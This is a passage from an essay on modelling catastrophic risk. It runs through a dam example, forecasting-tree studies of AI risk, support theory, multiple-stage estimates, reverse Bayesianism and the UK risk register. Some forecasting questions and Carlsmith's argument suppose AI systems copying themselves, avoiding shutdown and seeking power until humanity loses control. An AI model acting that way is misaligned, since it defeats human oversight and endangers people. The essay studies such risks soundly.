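The interviewers asked for events that the interviewee thought were at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in the tree had already happened. This threshold excludes events that would be startling but almost certainly won't occur. It applies only to the evidence. The catastrophe itself can be much less likely, and the eight forecasters gave it an average probability of 0.25%. The dam's gate test would also meet the threshold because it has a 10% chance of a bad result, even though a blocked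 spillway destroys the dam only twice in 100,000 years.

McCaslin and colleagues aren't sure that 10% was the right minimum probability. Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events, and the minimum may have led them to choose events with a probability near 10% when more probable events would have made better questions.

For comparison, the forecasters rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due to be answered by about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about one time in 40 if there were no real difference). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

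Scores for separate questions can't simply be added, because the answers to two questions may provide much of the same information. McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked seven of the forecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four high-scoring questions. On average, their estimate of the catastrophe's probability would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did.

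### Outliers and changing answers

Without one forecaster's answers to one question, the ninefold advantage over the popular questions would shrink to about sixfold. That question, the top scorer for 2030, was whether AI systems would shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections or other essential parts of life. It averaged 3.55% of the maximum score, but this forecaster's answers gave it 25%. The forecaster thought the event had a 0.5% chance of happening, well under the minimum set for interviewees, but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. The other seven forecasters' answers gave the question an average score of about 0.5% of the maximum.

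A single extreme answer also produced the top score for the later dates. McCaslin and colleagues defend including such answers because an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. But the forecaster who answered 25% to the 2030 question had answered 1.8% two months earlier, when the question was worded the same way, and a view that changes that much is a weak basis for a ranking even if a faction shares it.

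The other forecasters changed their answers too. The correlation between the one-minute and 20-minute scores was 0.03 for the 2030 questions and 0.99 for the questions about 2050 to 2070.

Some of the changes may have been improvements, because the forecasters had much more time in the later survey and the researchers had reworded a few questions. For example, a question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, had zero value according to every forecaster's quick answers but later ranked second among the 2030 questions. A few very large scores, which can dominate a correlation, probably account for much of the 0.99. For the lower-scoring questions about 2050 to 2070, the correlation was only 0.1 to 0.4.

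The comparison with popular questions also wasn't entirely fair. Most of the interview questions had passed a filter based on their estimated value of information, while the researchers chose the platform questions mainly for their number of users. For 2030 this probably made little difference, because the quick ratings predicted the later ones badly. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the platforms also weren't trying to find questions of this kind.

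Conditional probabilities are hard to give. Forecasters often started with answers that couldn't all be true, because the catastrophe can't be less likely overall than it is in combination with some other event:

P(U) ≥ P(U given c) × P(c)

If the overall risk is 1% and an event has a 20% chance of happening, the risk if it happens can't be above 5%. The survey asked forecasters to revise answers that broke this rule. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends keeping inconsistent answers, arguing that a question must be informative if thinking about it changed someone's mind. But this confuses what people learn by thinking about a question with what they would learn from its answer. A modeler deciding whether to pay for the answer needs to know only what they would learn from it.

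The method assumes that people can predict their own reactions. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, two of the forecasters raised their probability of the catastrophe about fourfold, before any of the 2030 questions had reached its deadline. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the exercise itself may have caused the increases. They propose asking participants again once the 2030 answers are known, to see whether their beliefs change as they predicted. They also propose repeating the exercise with more forecasters and in other fields, such as nuclear policy and climate change.

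Those repeats would be easier if a language model could propose the questions. The Forum post describes a 2023 contest in which participants wrote questions and rated them by the same measure, along with questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5. They didn't know which questions were the model's, and those scored higher on average. The contest was too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that a modeler may not need 24 interviews to get a list of candidates.

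### When people disagree about what matters

The value of information, measured by how much it would change a belief, depends on who holds the belief. Someone who is sure that the gate is sound expects to learn nothing from a test, while a colleague with doubts expects to learn a lot.

The institute found such differences in an earlier project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven AI risk sceptics and 11 worried participants spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for questions that would change their minds. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, the worried group's was 20%, and neither group had moved far towards the other.

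The most informative questions for the sceptics tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. The most informative ones for the worried participants were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One of the best shared questions was whether evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

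The conditional-trees study found a similar split when 11 worried experts answered some of its questions. One question was whether, by 2070, there would still be no AI system that was both highly capable and, by expert judgement, aligned. It scored highest with the experts, at 14.7% of the maximum, but only 0.37% with the superforecasters. On average, a "yes" would make the experts more worried and the superforecasters slightly less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took "yes" to mean that highly capable AI probably didn't exist at all. Only four to six experts answered each question, so the difference could also be noise.

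A modeler can't learn what one group would find informative by asking another. The institute asked staff and collaborators who knew the experts well to rate questions on the experts' behalf. For the 2030 questions, their ratings were negatively correlated with the experts' own scores. One question, picked at random from the bottom half of the stand-ins' list, ranked second with the experts.

If a model is meant for people who disagree, a scenario that one group considers decisive can still get a low average score. It makes more sense to give a scenario its own branch if it ranks high for any of the main groups. Each group can then enter its own probability and see how much of the disagreement comes from that branch.

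### When nobody can find out in time

The owner can pay for a gate test, but many of the institute's questions are about events that people can only wait for. The superforecasters' top-scoring question was whether, by 2050, AI systems would cause more than a million deaths that no human intended, followed by a response that experts considered ineffective. The answer might change many minds, but a "yes" would come only after the deaths. Even a harmless indicator is useless for a decision that has to be made before it appears. The belief measure doesn't reflect when the answer arrives or what it costs.

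The criterion works worst for a serious scenario that no one can investigate. Earthquakes cause 30 of the dam's 100 failures. If the fault lies too deep to survey and strong earthquakes are too rare for a few more decades of records to help, no available study would change the estimate of 30 or any decision based on it. But leaving earthquakes out of the model would lower the total from 100 failures to 70.

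Leaving out the earthquake branch would also lead the owner to worse decisions. Earthquake failures cost an average of $300,000 a year. If a warning system for the valley cost $100,000 a year and halved the harm from those failures, it would save $150,000 a year, a net gain of $50,000. Without the earthquake branch, the owner would see no reason to install the system. Including the scenario is therefore worth $50,000 a year, over six times the value of the gate test, even though nobody learns anything new about earthquakes.

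The engineer has to choose among studies that exist, and ranking scenarios by what those studies could reveal would put the gate ahead of earthquakes. Earthquakes would score above zero if the engineer could consult an expert who knew everything about the fault. Calculating the value of that perfect information can show whether a new survey technique would be worth developing.

The same problem arises with scenarios that engineers already understand well. If they knew from river records that the rate of failures from floods was exactly 60 per 100,000 years, further study of floods would be worthless, but floods would still be the dam's largest risk.

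High value of information is a good reason to give a scenario a central place in the model, because the engineer needs a separate input for the test result. If the value is low, that is a reason to spend the research budget elsewhere, but it doesn't justify removing the scenario's branch.

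## How naming a scenario changes the probability it is given

Once the dam's blocked spillway has its own branch, someone has to estimate its probability. If the estimate comes from counting blockages in the dam's records, naming the scenario doesn't change it. But estimates for rare scenarios usually rest on judgement, and people tend to give a scenario a higher probability when it is named than when it is included in a broader category without being mentioned. Giving a scenario its own branch can therefore raise the model's total probability even though nobody has learned anything new about the dam.

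### A car that won't start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice what is missing from a list of causes. They showed college students a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and divided the delays among the branches.

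Two more groups saw a version from which the researchers had pruned three of the named branches. The instructions warned every group that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. If the students had allowed for the missing branches, "other" would have absorbed their shares. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
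|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| Other | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| *"Other" with the missing shares added* | *7.8%* | *46.8%* | *61.1%* |

With the first pruned tree, "other" less than doubled, when it should have grown sixfold. Only about a sixth of the missing share went to "other", and the rest went to the branches that were still visible. With the second pruned tree, a little over a quarter of the missing share went to "other".

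These answers had to add up to 100, so they show only how people divide a fixed total. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower probability to a starting failure of any kind than people who saw the full tree. That study is closer to a catastrophe model, where the total can change.

The researchers repeated the first experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. "Other" should have been 44.1% on the pruned tree, and the mechanics gave it 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people, which is slightly harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", against 16% for the students who saw the same tree. Only 29 mechanics took part, though. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes a later experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were also less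 biased but still didn't adjust fully.

Fischhoff and colleagues also tested promotion directly in their 1978 experiments. When they presented one branch as two, people considered it more important.

The remedy depends on the cause, and Russo and Kolzow tested three possible causes in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). People may not think of the missing problems, in which case a longer list helps. They may find the categories ambiguous and file a missing problem under a branch they can see, in which case the branches need tighter definitions. Or they may trust the diagram and assume that whoever drew it included the main problems. That assumption is often reasonable, and an engineer who inherits a dam model from a careful colleague would probably make it.

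### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description has a "support", written s, which is the strength of the evidence for it as the person sees it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is then

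P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, illustrate the theory's central inequality with homicide. Let H be "homicide", H₁ "homicide by an acquaintance" and H₂ "homicide by a stranger". Then

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

Dividing homicide into two named kinds tends to increase the support it receives, although the event is the same. Judging each kind separately and adding the results tends to increase the support further. Replacing a broad category with named parts is called unpacking. It can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and make familiar ones more prominent.

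*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment in which 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The second group gave the same possibilities, now divided between the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", an average total of 69%. Their average for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

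In another of their experiments, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated only one of four outcomes, which between them covered everything that could happen:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
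| Total | 164% |

Forgetfulness can't easily explain this total, since physicians know that a patient might live for another five years. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute it to people paying more attention to the named outcome than to the ones grouped together as its alternative. When they gave medical students only two outcomes, survival or death in hospital, the separate estimates were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. The excess appeared when the alternative combined several possibilities, as a residual category does, so people don't inflate the probability of everything they are asked about.

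The effect can change decisions as well. Medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache, along with one or more possible diagnoses. When sinusitis was the only one named, 20% of the students ordered a brain scan. When the list included four more serious diagnoses, 32% did.

Koehler and colleagues found that totals above 100% are normal. They asked 115 people to estimate the chance of each of four social science majors for a student who had to be majoring in one of them. Only seven gave totals of 100% or less. The totals were higher when the evidence fitted all four subjects. For example, a course in statistics made each major seem more likely than a course in physics did. The same thing could happen with the dam. Learning that it is old may be a good reason to expect more failures, but it can't increase every scenario's share of them.

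### Where the effect weakens or reverses

Unpacking a category into named examples doesn't always raise its estimated probability. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that judged probabilities can add up to less than 100% as well as more. They revised the theory's basic equation to allow for totals other than 100% even when there are only two possibilities. In 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues reported that naming atypical examples can lower the probability given to the whole category. An engineer who unpacks "other" into "a meteorite, a falling satellite or anything else" may make the category seem far-fetched.

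*Support Theory* reports that the effect is weaker when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities, so it is probably better to ask how many of 100,000 dams would fail than to ask for a percentage. This won't remove the problem, because the effect also appeared in the car experiment, which asked for frequencies.

The lower estimate may also be the wrong one. The Stanford doctors who saw the longer list may have estimated better, because the shorter list left out appendicitis. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking as a way to reduce overconfidence, provided that people compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. Unpacking only some of the possibilities can distort the estimates. An engineer who gives a full page to blocked spillways and a single line to floods is likely to overestimate the probability of blocked spillways.

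### The pull towards an even split

The number of categories also affects the probability each one is given. When people know little about a set of possibilities, they tend to start by giving each the same probability and then adjust too little. With n categories they start at 1/n, so adding a category changes their answers. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed this in 2003 by asking whether Sunday would be the hottest day of the coming week. Answers were pulled towards one-half when the wording suggested two possibilities, Sunday or not Sunday, and towards one-seventh when it brought to mind the seven days. Fox and Robert Clemen found the same bias in 2005 in the standard procedure of decision analysis, where the analyst draws up the categories before asking an expert for probabilities.

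A simple way to picture the bias is as a weighted average of the even split and what the person would otherwise believe, b:

estimate = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × b

Suppose an engineer's beliefs match the dam model exactly, but the engineer gives the even split a weight of w = 0.2. The table shows the share of failures the engineer would assign to each entry before and after the blocked spillway gets its own line.

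| Entry | Three entries | Four entries |
|---|---|---|
| Floods over the top | 54.7% | 53.0% |
| Earthquakes | 30.7% | 29.0% |
| Blocked spillway | in "other" | 6.6% |
| Other | 14.7% | 11.4% |

The engineer gives the blocked spillway 6.6%, although their underlying belief is 2%. Naming it separately raises the combined share of the spillway and the rest of "other" from 14.7% to 18%. The error is easy to miss because the shares still add up to 100%. Small scenarios gain the most because they are furthest below the even split and because people often know less about them than about large ones.

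### Two plus eight, or four plus ten

In the dam model, "other" covers 10 failures per 100,000 years, of which the blocked spillway causes 2. Giving the blocked spillway its own line coherently means moving those 2 failures to that line and leaving 8 in "other."

| Entry | Before | Coherent promotion | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods over the top | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Earthquakes | 30 | 30 | 30 |
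| Blocked spillway | in "other" | 2 | 4 |
| Other | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 104 |

The engineer typically makes two mistakes. Having just pictured logs jammed in the channel, the engineer gives the blocked spillway 4 failures instead of 2. The engineer also leaves "other" at 10 because it still looks like a category for everything else, so the blocked spillway's 2 failures are counted twice. Each mistake adds 2 to the total.

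An extra 4% is small next to the uncertainty about the gate, so one such error wouldn't matter much, but repeated errors are more serious. If the engineer later promotes the sixteen small scenarios in the same way, doubling each from 0.5 to 1 and never reducing "other", the total reaches 120, and the dam appears more dangerous after each study.

The total may legitimately rise if naming the scenario leads the engineer to evidence they can cite, such as a maintenance log that records more blockages than anyone had assumed.

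### Too many steps in a chain

Dividing a category into alternatives tends to raise its probability. Dividing a single path into required steps can do the opposite, because every step multiplies the result by a number below one. The dam model has debris blocking the spillway once in 500 years. An engineer could build that figure from four steps. A storm washes trees into the reservoir once in 20 years, the trees reach the spillway in 40% of those storms, they lodge there in 40% of those cases, and 25% of the time the crew can't clear them before the water rises:

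1/20 per year × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 1/500 per year

The last figure is high because a storm strong enough to uproot trees may also flood the access road. On a calm day the crew would fail only 5% of the time. If the engineer used 5%, the estimate would be one blockage in 2,500 years, and the scenario would account for 0.4 failures instead of 2, too few to pass a 1% threshold.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People who estimate a long chain of events often forget that each probability should assume all the earlier steps have happened. They are also reluctant to call any step nearly certain, and they leave out other routes to the same result. In Yudkowsky's example, Nate Silver in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. But a candidate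 who has survived five stages is stronger than he looked at the start. Chances of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90% would have given about 14%. Trump won the nomination, although one win can't prove that 2% was wrong.

The best-known dispute about this concerns Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

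| Step | Carlsmith's 2021 figure |
|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable and can plan strategically | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that do | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
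| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| Product | about 5% |

The figures are now historical. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

Critics thought that structuring the argument as a series of steps had lowered the estimate. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reviewed the report, argued in a later essay that disaster could come about in many ways, while a good outcome requires many things to go right. The product of the steps' probabilities is sensitive to small errors in the same direction. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by ten percentage points and the last to 100% would give 12.7%, about two and a half times his estimate.

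The case for the chain is that people also make the opposite mistake and overestimate detailed scenarios. In 1983, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that professional forecasters had given a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations with the United States than to a break for any reason. People can overlook how many things a vivid story requires, and a chain lists them. It also lets a critic say which step is wrong. Someone who would give the third step 80% can quickly work out that this doubles Carlsmith's result, but couldn't make that correction from the final 5% alone.

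The objection to long chains also applies to arguments for safety. Murray and colleagues note that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, needs extremely high confidence in every supporting claim before anyone can be highly confident in the conclusion. If ten independent claims are each 95% likely, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. Any conclusion tends to look unlikely when an analyst breaks it into required steps, so a long chain is not enough to show that an estimate is too low. A fairer test is to write out a chain for the opposite outcome as well. If "the dam fails" comes to 5% and "the dam survives" comes to 60%, the two don't add up to 100%, so at least one of the chains has a wrong number or a missing route.

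### A scenario nobody had thought of

The model already included the blocked spillway under "other". An engineer may also discover a cause that the model didn't cover, such as an unmapped, abandoned mine tunnel under the dam. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't account for this discovery, because it can't raise a probability from zero or assign one to a possibility outside the model.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for such discoveries. When a new possibility appears, it takes probability from all the old ones in proportion. If the new possibility receives a probability δ, each old probability p becomes p × (1 − δ), so the ratio between any two old possibilities E and F is unchanged:

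P_new(E) / P_new(F) = P_old(E) / P_old(F)

The name comes from the direction of the change. Ordinary updating eliminates possibilities and scales up the remaining ones in proportion, whereas this rule adds possibilities and scales down the old ones.

Suppose the engineer thinks the tunnel will destroy 5 out of 100,000 dams in a year. The old possibilities include "no failure", which covers 99,900 of those dams.

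| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 99,900 | 99,895.005 |
| Floods over the top | 60 | 59.997 |
| Earthquakes | 30 | 29.9985 |
| Other | 10 | 9.9995 |
| Mine tunnel | not in the model | 5 |

Floods are still twice as likely as earthquakes, and nearly all of the tunnel's probability comes from "no failure" because that was by far the largest possibility. The dam's total rises to about 105, and this time the increase is correct. Scaling down the known failures to keep the total at 100 would be a mistake.

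Karni and Vierø treat splitting an existing possibility differently from adding a new one. They build the list of possibilities from the actions a person can take and the results that could follow. If the dam's owner can repair the gate or leave it, and the dam can hold or fail, there are 2² = 4 possibilities, one for each way of matching results to actions. Adding a third result, such as the dam holding but releasing poisonous sediment, makes 3² = 9, and the probability given to the five new possibilities comes from the four old ones. Adding a third action instead, such as building a second gate, makes 2³ = 8. Each old possibility then splits into two parts whose probabilities must add up to the original, just as the blocked spillway and the rest of "other" must add up to 10.

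In the dam model, known scenarios account for all 10 failures in "other", so the tunnel's 5 failures add to the total. If the engineer had meant "other" to include causes nobody had imagined, the second rule would apply, and the 5 should come out of the 10 unless the discovery suggests that the allowance was too small. Many models don't specify what their residual category includes, so it's impossible to tell whether a new branch should raise the total.

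Some discoveries don't fit either rule neatly. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. People already knew about both the bowls and the disease, and later discovered the link between them. Karni and Vierø would again take probability proportionally from the other possibilities and give it to the link that had seemed impossible. But learning about the mosquitoes would also have given people reason to reconsider other sources of the fever.

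The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson press the objection that the ratios between the old possibilities shouldn't always stay fixed, because becoming aware of a new one can affect how they compare. If the engineer realises that an earthquake could bend the frame of the backup gate, earthquakes become more worrying relative to floods. Defenders of the rule can answer that the engineer first adds the new possibility with the old ratios fixed, then revises them in light of what it implies. That keeps the rule intact but makes it less useful, because it doesn't help the engineer work out the second change.

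Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to discoveries that rule out something once thought possible. The larger gap is that the rule gives no value for δ. The engineer can use it to make room for the mine tunnel, but someone still has to estimate how dangerous the tunnel is.

### Checks before and after a split

The simplest safeguard is to write down the total and the size of the "other" category before anyone names the new scenario. Afterwards, the new scenario and what is left of "other" should add up to the old figure for "other". If they come to 14 instead of 10, the engineer should find evidence for the extra 4 or remove it.

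It helps to have different people estimate the parts and the whole. The Tel Aviv physicians' total of 164% was noticeable because each of them saw only one outcome. Someone who estimates every part can make the numbers add up without noticing that they have adjusted the wrong ones. If the two groups disagree, either could be right, since the people who estimated the parts may have remembered something the others forgot.

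Scaling the parts to fit the total is a poor way to settle the difference. If one group gives "other" 10 failures and another gives 4 to the blocked spillway and 10 to the rest, multiplying the second group's figures by 10/14 produces 2.9 and 7.1. This corrects the total, but the figure for the blocked spillway is still almost 50% too high. The engineer would do better to go back to the event tree and check how often debris blocks the spillway and how often the gate then fails.

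The engineer can detect a pull towards an even split by asking two similar groups about the same scenario, using lists of different lengths. With the weight of 0.2 used earlier, the blocked spillway would get 6.6% on a list of four entries but about 2.7% on a list of nineteen, which names each of the sixteen small scenarios. This gap shows that the form is influencing the answer. If the pull is equally strong on both lists, the engineer can use the two results to calculate both its strength and the underlying belief of 2%. Real answers will be too noisy for a precise estimate.

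Branches that overlap can inflate the total even when every estimate is sound. For two branches A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

and a model that simply adds its branches leaves out the last term. If a new engineer at the dam reads "floods over the top" as including failures caused by a blocked spillway, that branch rises to 62 while the blocked spillway keeps its own 2, and the total becomes 102.

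The engineer can find such overlaps by writing short accounts of about twenty dam failures, real and invented, and having two people sort them into branches separately. An account that fits no branch belongs in "other", and one that fits two shows that those branches overlap. For example, an earthquake might bend the gate's frame without anyone noticing, and the dam might fail two years later when debris blocks the spillway. The engineer could count this failure under earthquakes or under the blocked spillway. Either choice gives the right total, as long as the branch definitions specify where such failures go and everyone who estimates a branch follows them.

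## Scenarios that cannot be given a credible probability

Suppose a crack runs across a hillside above a dam. The slope might slide into the reservoir and push a wave over the dam, as happened at Italy's Vajont dam in 1963, killing about 2,000 people. But nobody has seen this slope move, and the geologists who inspect it won't give a probability that it will slide. Without one, the engineer can't calculate how much the landslide adds to the total risk, how sensitive the total is to it, or how valuable it would be to study the slope.

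Some analysts would give the landslide a prominent place anyway, because it is plausible and severe. Others reply that an engineer who refuses to state a probability still assumes one implicitly.

### Two views of a missing number

The best argument for not assigning a probability is that an invented number looks the same as a measured one once it is in the model. If the engineer presses the geologists, their guesses might run from one in a million to one in 1,000 a year. The landslide would then cause between 0.1 and 100 failures per 100,000 years, and the dam's total would be between 100.1 and 200. The midpoint of the landslide's range on a logarithmic scale, about 3 failures, reflects only how far apart the guesses are, but in the model it would look comparable to the blocked spillway's 2.

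The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the British government's risk assessment in 2021. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, the Academy advised officials not to set priorities mainly by likelihood, because they can't assess it with much confidence for every risk. The Academy wanted them to consider impact and how well prepared the country was, and the Inquiry agreed.

The opposing argument is that every decision implies a probability. Suppose sensors on the slope would cost $20,000 a year and give the crew time to lower the reservoir before a slide. A dam failure costs $1 billion, so the sensors are worth buying if the yearly chance of a slide is above

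$20,000 / $1,000,000,000 = 1 in 50,000

An owner who declines to buy protection against a landslide is acting as if its probability were too low to justify the price, and an engineer who leaves the landslide out of the total is treating its probability as zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people have to use rough, contested probabilities when they can't avoid a choice and doing nothing is one of the options. The engineers who warned NASA against launching Challenger also had no large statistical trials to rely on.

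This second view is right about decisions, but a decision often doesn't require an exact probability. The owner only has to judge whether a slide is more or less likely than one in 50,000, and geologists who refuse to give a best estimate may be willing to answer that. The first view is stronger for the model's total, which a single guess could double. But it doesn't help an owner who can afford only one precaution against ten plausible disasters if each would destroy the dam, because they can't be ranked by severity.

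### Reasonable worst cases in the UK

The British government compromises between the two views. Its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country, describes each risk by a "reasonable worst-case scenario". *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes.

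The Cabinet Office requires a scenario in the register to have a substantial impact at national level. Under official guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario should also be "challenging yet plausible" and rest on evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. Using a reasonable worst case for every risk stops officials from comparing the best case of one with the worst case of another. The scenario must also be representative of the consequences and meet a minimum likelihood, so the register still makes some use of probability.

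Officials then score the scenario on two scales:

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The likelihood covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and the next two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. Panels from industry, charities, universities and local areas review the results.

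Wide probability bands suit scenarios with poor evidence, since officials can agree on a band without agreeing on a figure. The dam has about a 0.5% chance of failing within five years, which scores 2. A failure caused by a blocked spillway has a 0.01% chance and scores 1. But the lowest band has no lower limit, so a one in 600 chance and a one in a billion chance get the same score.

The government published the latest edition of the register in July 2026. It lists 95 risks, eight as linked scenarios. New entries include a cyberattack on water infrastructure, two kinds of disruption to data infrastructure, interference in democracy and a "digital resilience failure". The government also raised its impact rating for a water supply failure to catastrophic, after further analysis found much larger effects on essential services. Some of the new entries draw on real events. The digital resilience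 failure, for instance, reflects the global IT outage of July 2024. A real event is strong evidence that a scenario is plausible, but if a register adds a scenario only after such an event, the addition will always come too late for the first disaster of that kind.

The government assesses slow-moving "chronic" risks, such as climate change and the evolving impact of artificial intelligence, by a separate method and does not include them among these scores. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a minister's answer to a question about adding AI loss-of-control scenarios to the register. The minister pointed out that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk.

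### A plan for influenza

Before Covid-19, the British assessments contained only two reasonable worst cases for human infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic, and the other was an outbreak of some other emerging disease. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry compared the deaths that officials assumed in each:

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic | Other emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
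| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

In the UK's 2019 risk assessment, the influenza pandemic scenario had 4,100 times as many deaths as the scenario for an emerging infectious disease, and no scenario lay between them. Officials assumed that influenza would represent every pandemic well enough. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that, as a result, they gave too little thought to the skills, technology and infrastructure that a pandemic of another disease might require, such as those for testing, contact tracing and isolation.

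The two scenarios also weren't comparable, because the influenza scenario left out the effect of any countermeasures, while the 2019 scenario for other diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. The figure of 200 deaths therefore reflected an assumed successful response as well as a milder threat.

The low figure came from the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. In 2013 the health department's expert committee called an event of that kind "likely" and "probable", but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything worse. The department then used SARS as the only basis for its scenario. This in effect gave worse outbreaks a probability of zero, which is what critics of leaving out estimates warn about. Even a 1% chance of a new disease as deadly as the influenza scenario would have meant 8,200 expected deaths, about 40 times the toll of the SARS-sized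 outbreak.

The Inquiry instead wanted less weight on likelihood and several scenarios for each risk, up to and beyond the reasonable worst case. It accepted that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk. But it rejected the claim that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable contemplation, because a pandemic-scale coronavirus outbreak was foreseeable after SARS and MERS. It called the lack of a scenario for such an outbreak a "fundamental error".

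Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that nobody could plan for everything. Her office did not have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios, and it relied on adapting general capabilities in an emergency. This is a good argument against having dozens of pandemic scenarios, but a weaker one against adding a third between the existing two, which had 200 and 820,000 deaths. The 2022 assessment included more generic pandemic scenarios, and the 2026 register has one for "disease X", an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill. Its impact is catastrophic and its likelihood is 5–25%.

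Officials can also misuse a reasonable worst case by pairing it with the wrong probability. A 2018 briefing for the incoming health secretary gave a 3% yearly chance of a pandemic, based on three in the 20th century, next to a worst case of 750,000 deaths. The 3% covers pandemics of any severity, but the 750,000 deaths apply only to the worst case, so multiplying them gives too high a figure for expected deaths, 22,500 a year. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* avoids this error by scoring the chance that the reasonable worst case itself will occur.

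### Collapsing ice cliffs

The collapse of an Antarctic glacier falls outside a five-year window, but an engineer designing a sea wall to last a century has to consider it. Many Antarctic glaciers end in a floating ice shelf, which slows the ice behind it. Its breakup can expose a cliff at the grounding line, where the glacier loses contact with the seabed. A tall enough cliff collapses under its own weight. Where the bed deepens inland, each collapse could expose a taller cliff, which would also collapse. Glaciologists call this runaway retreat marine ice-cliff instability.

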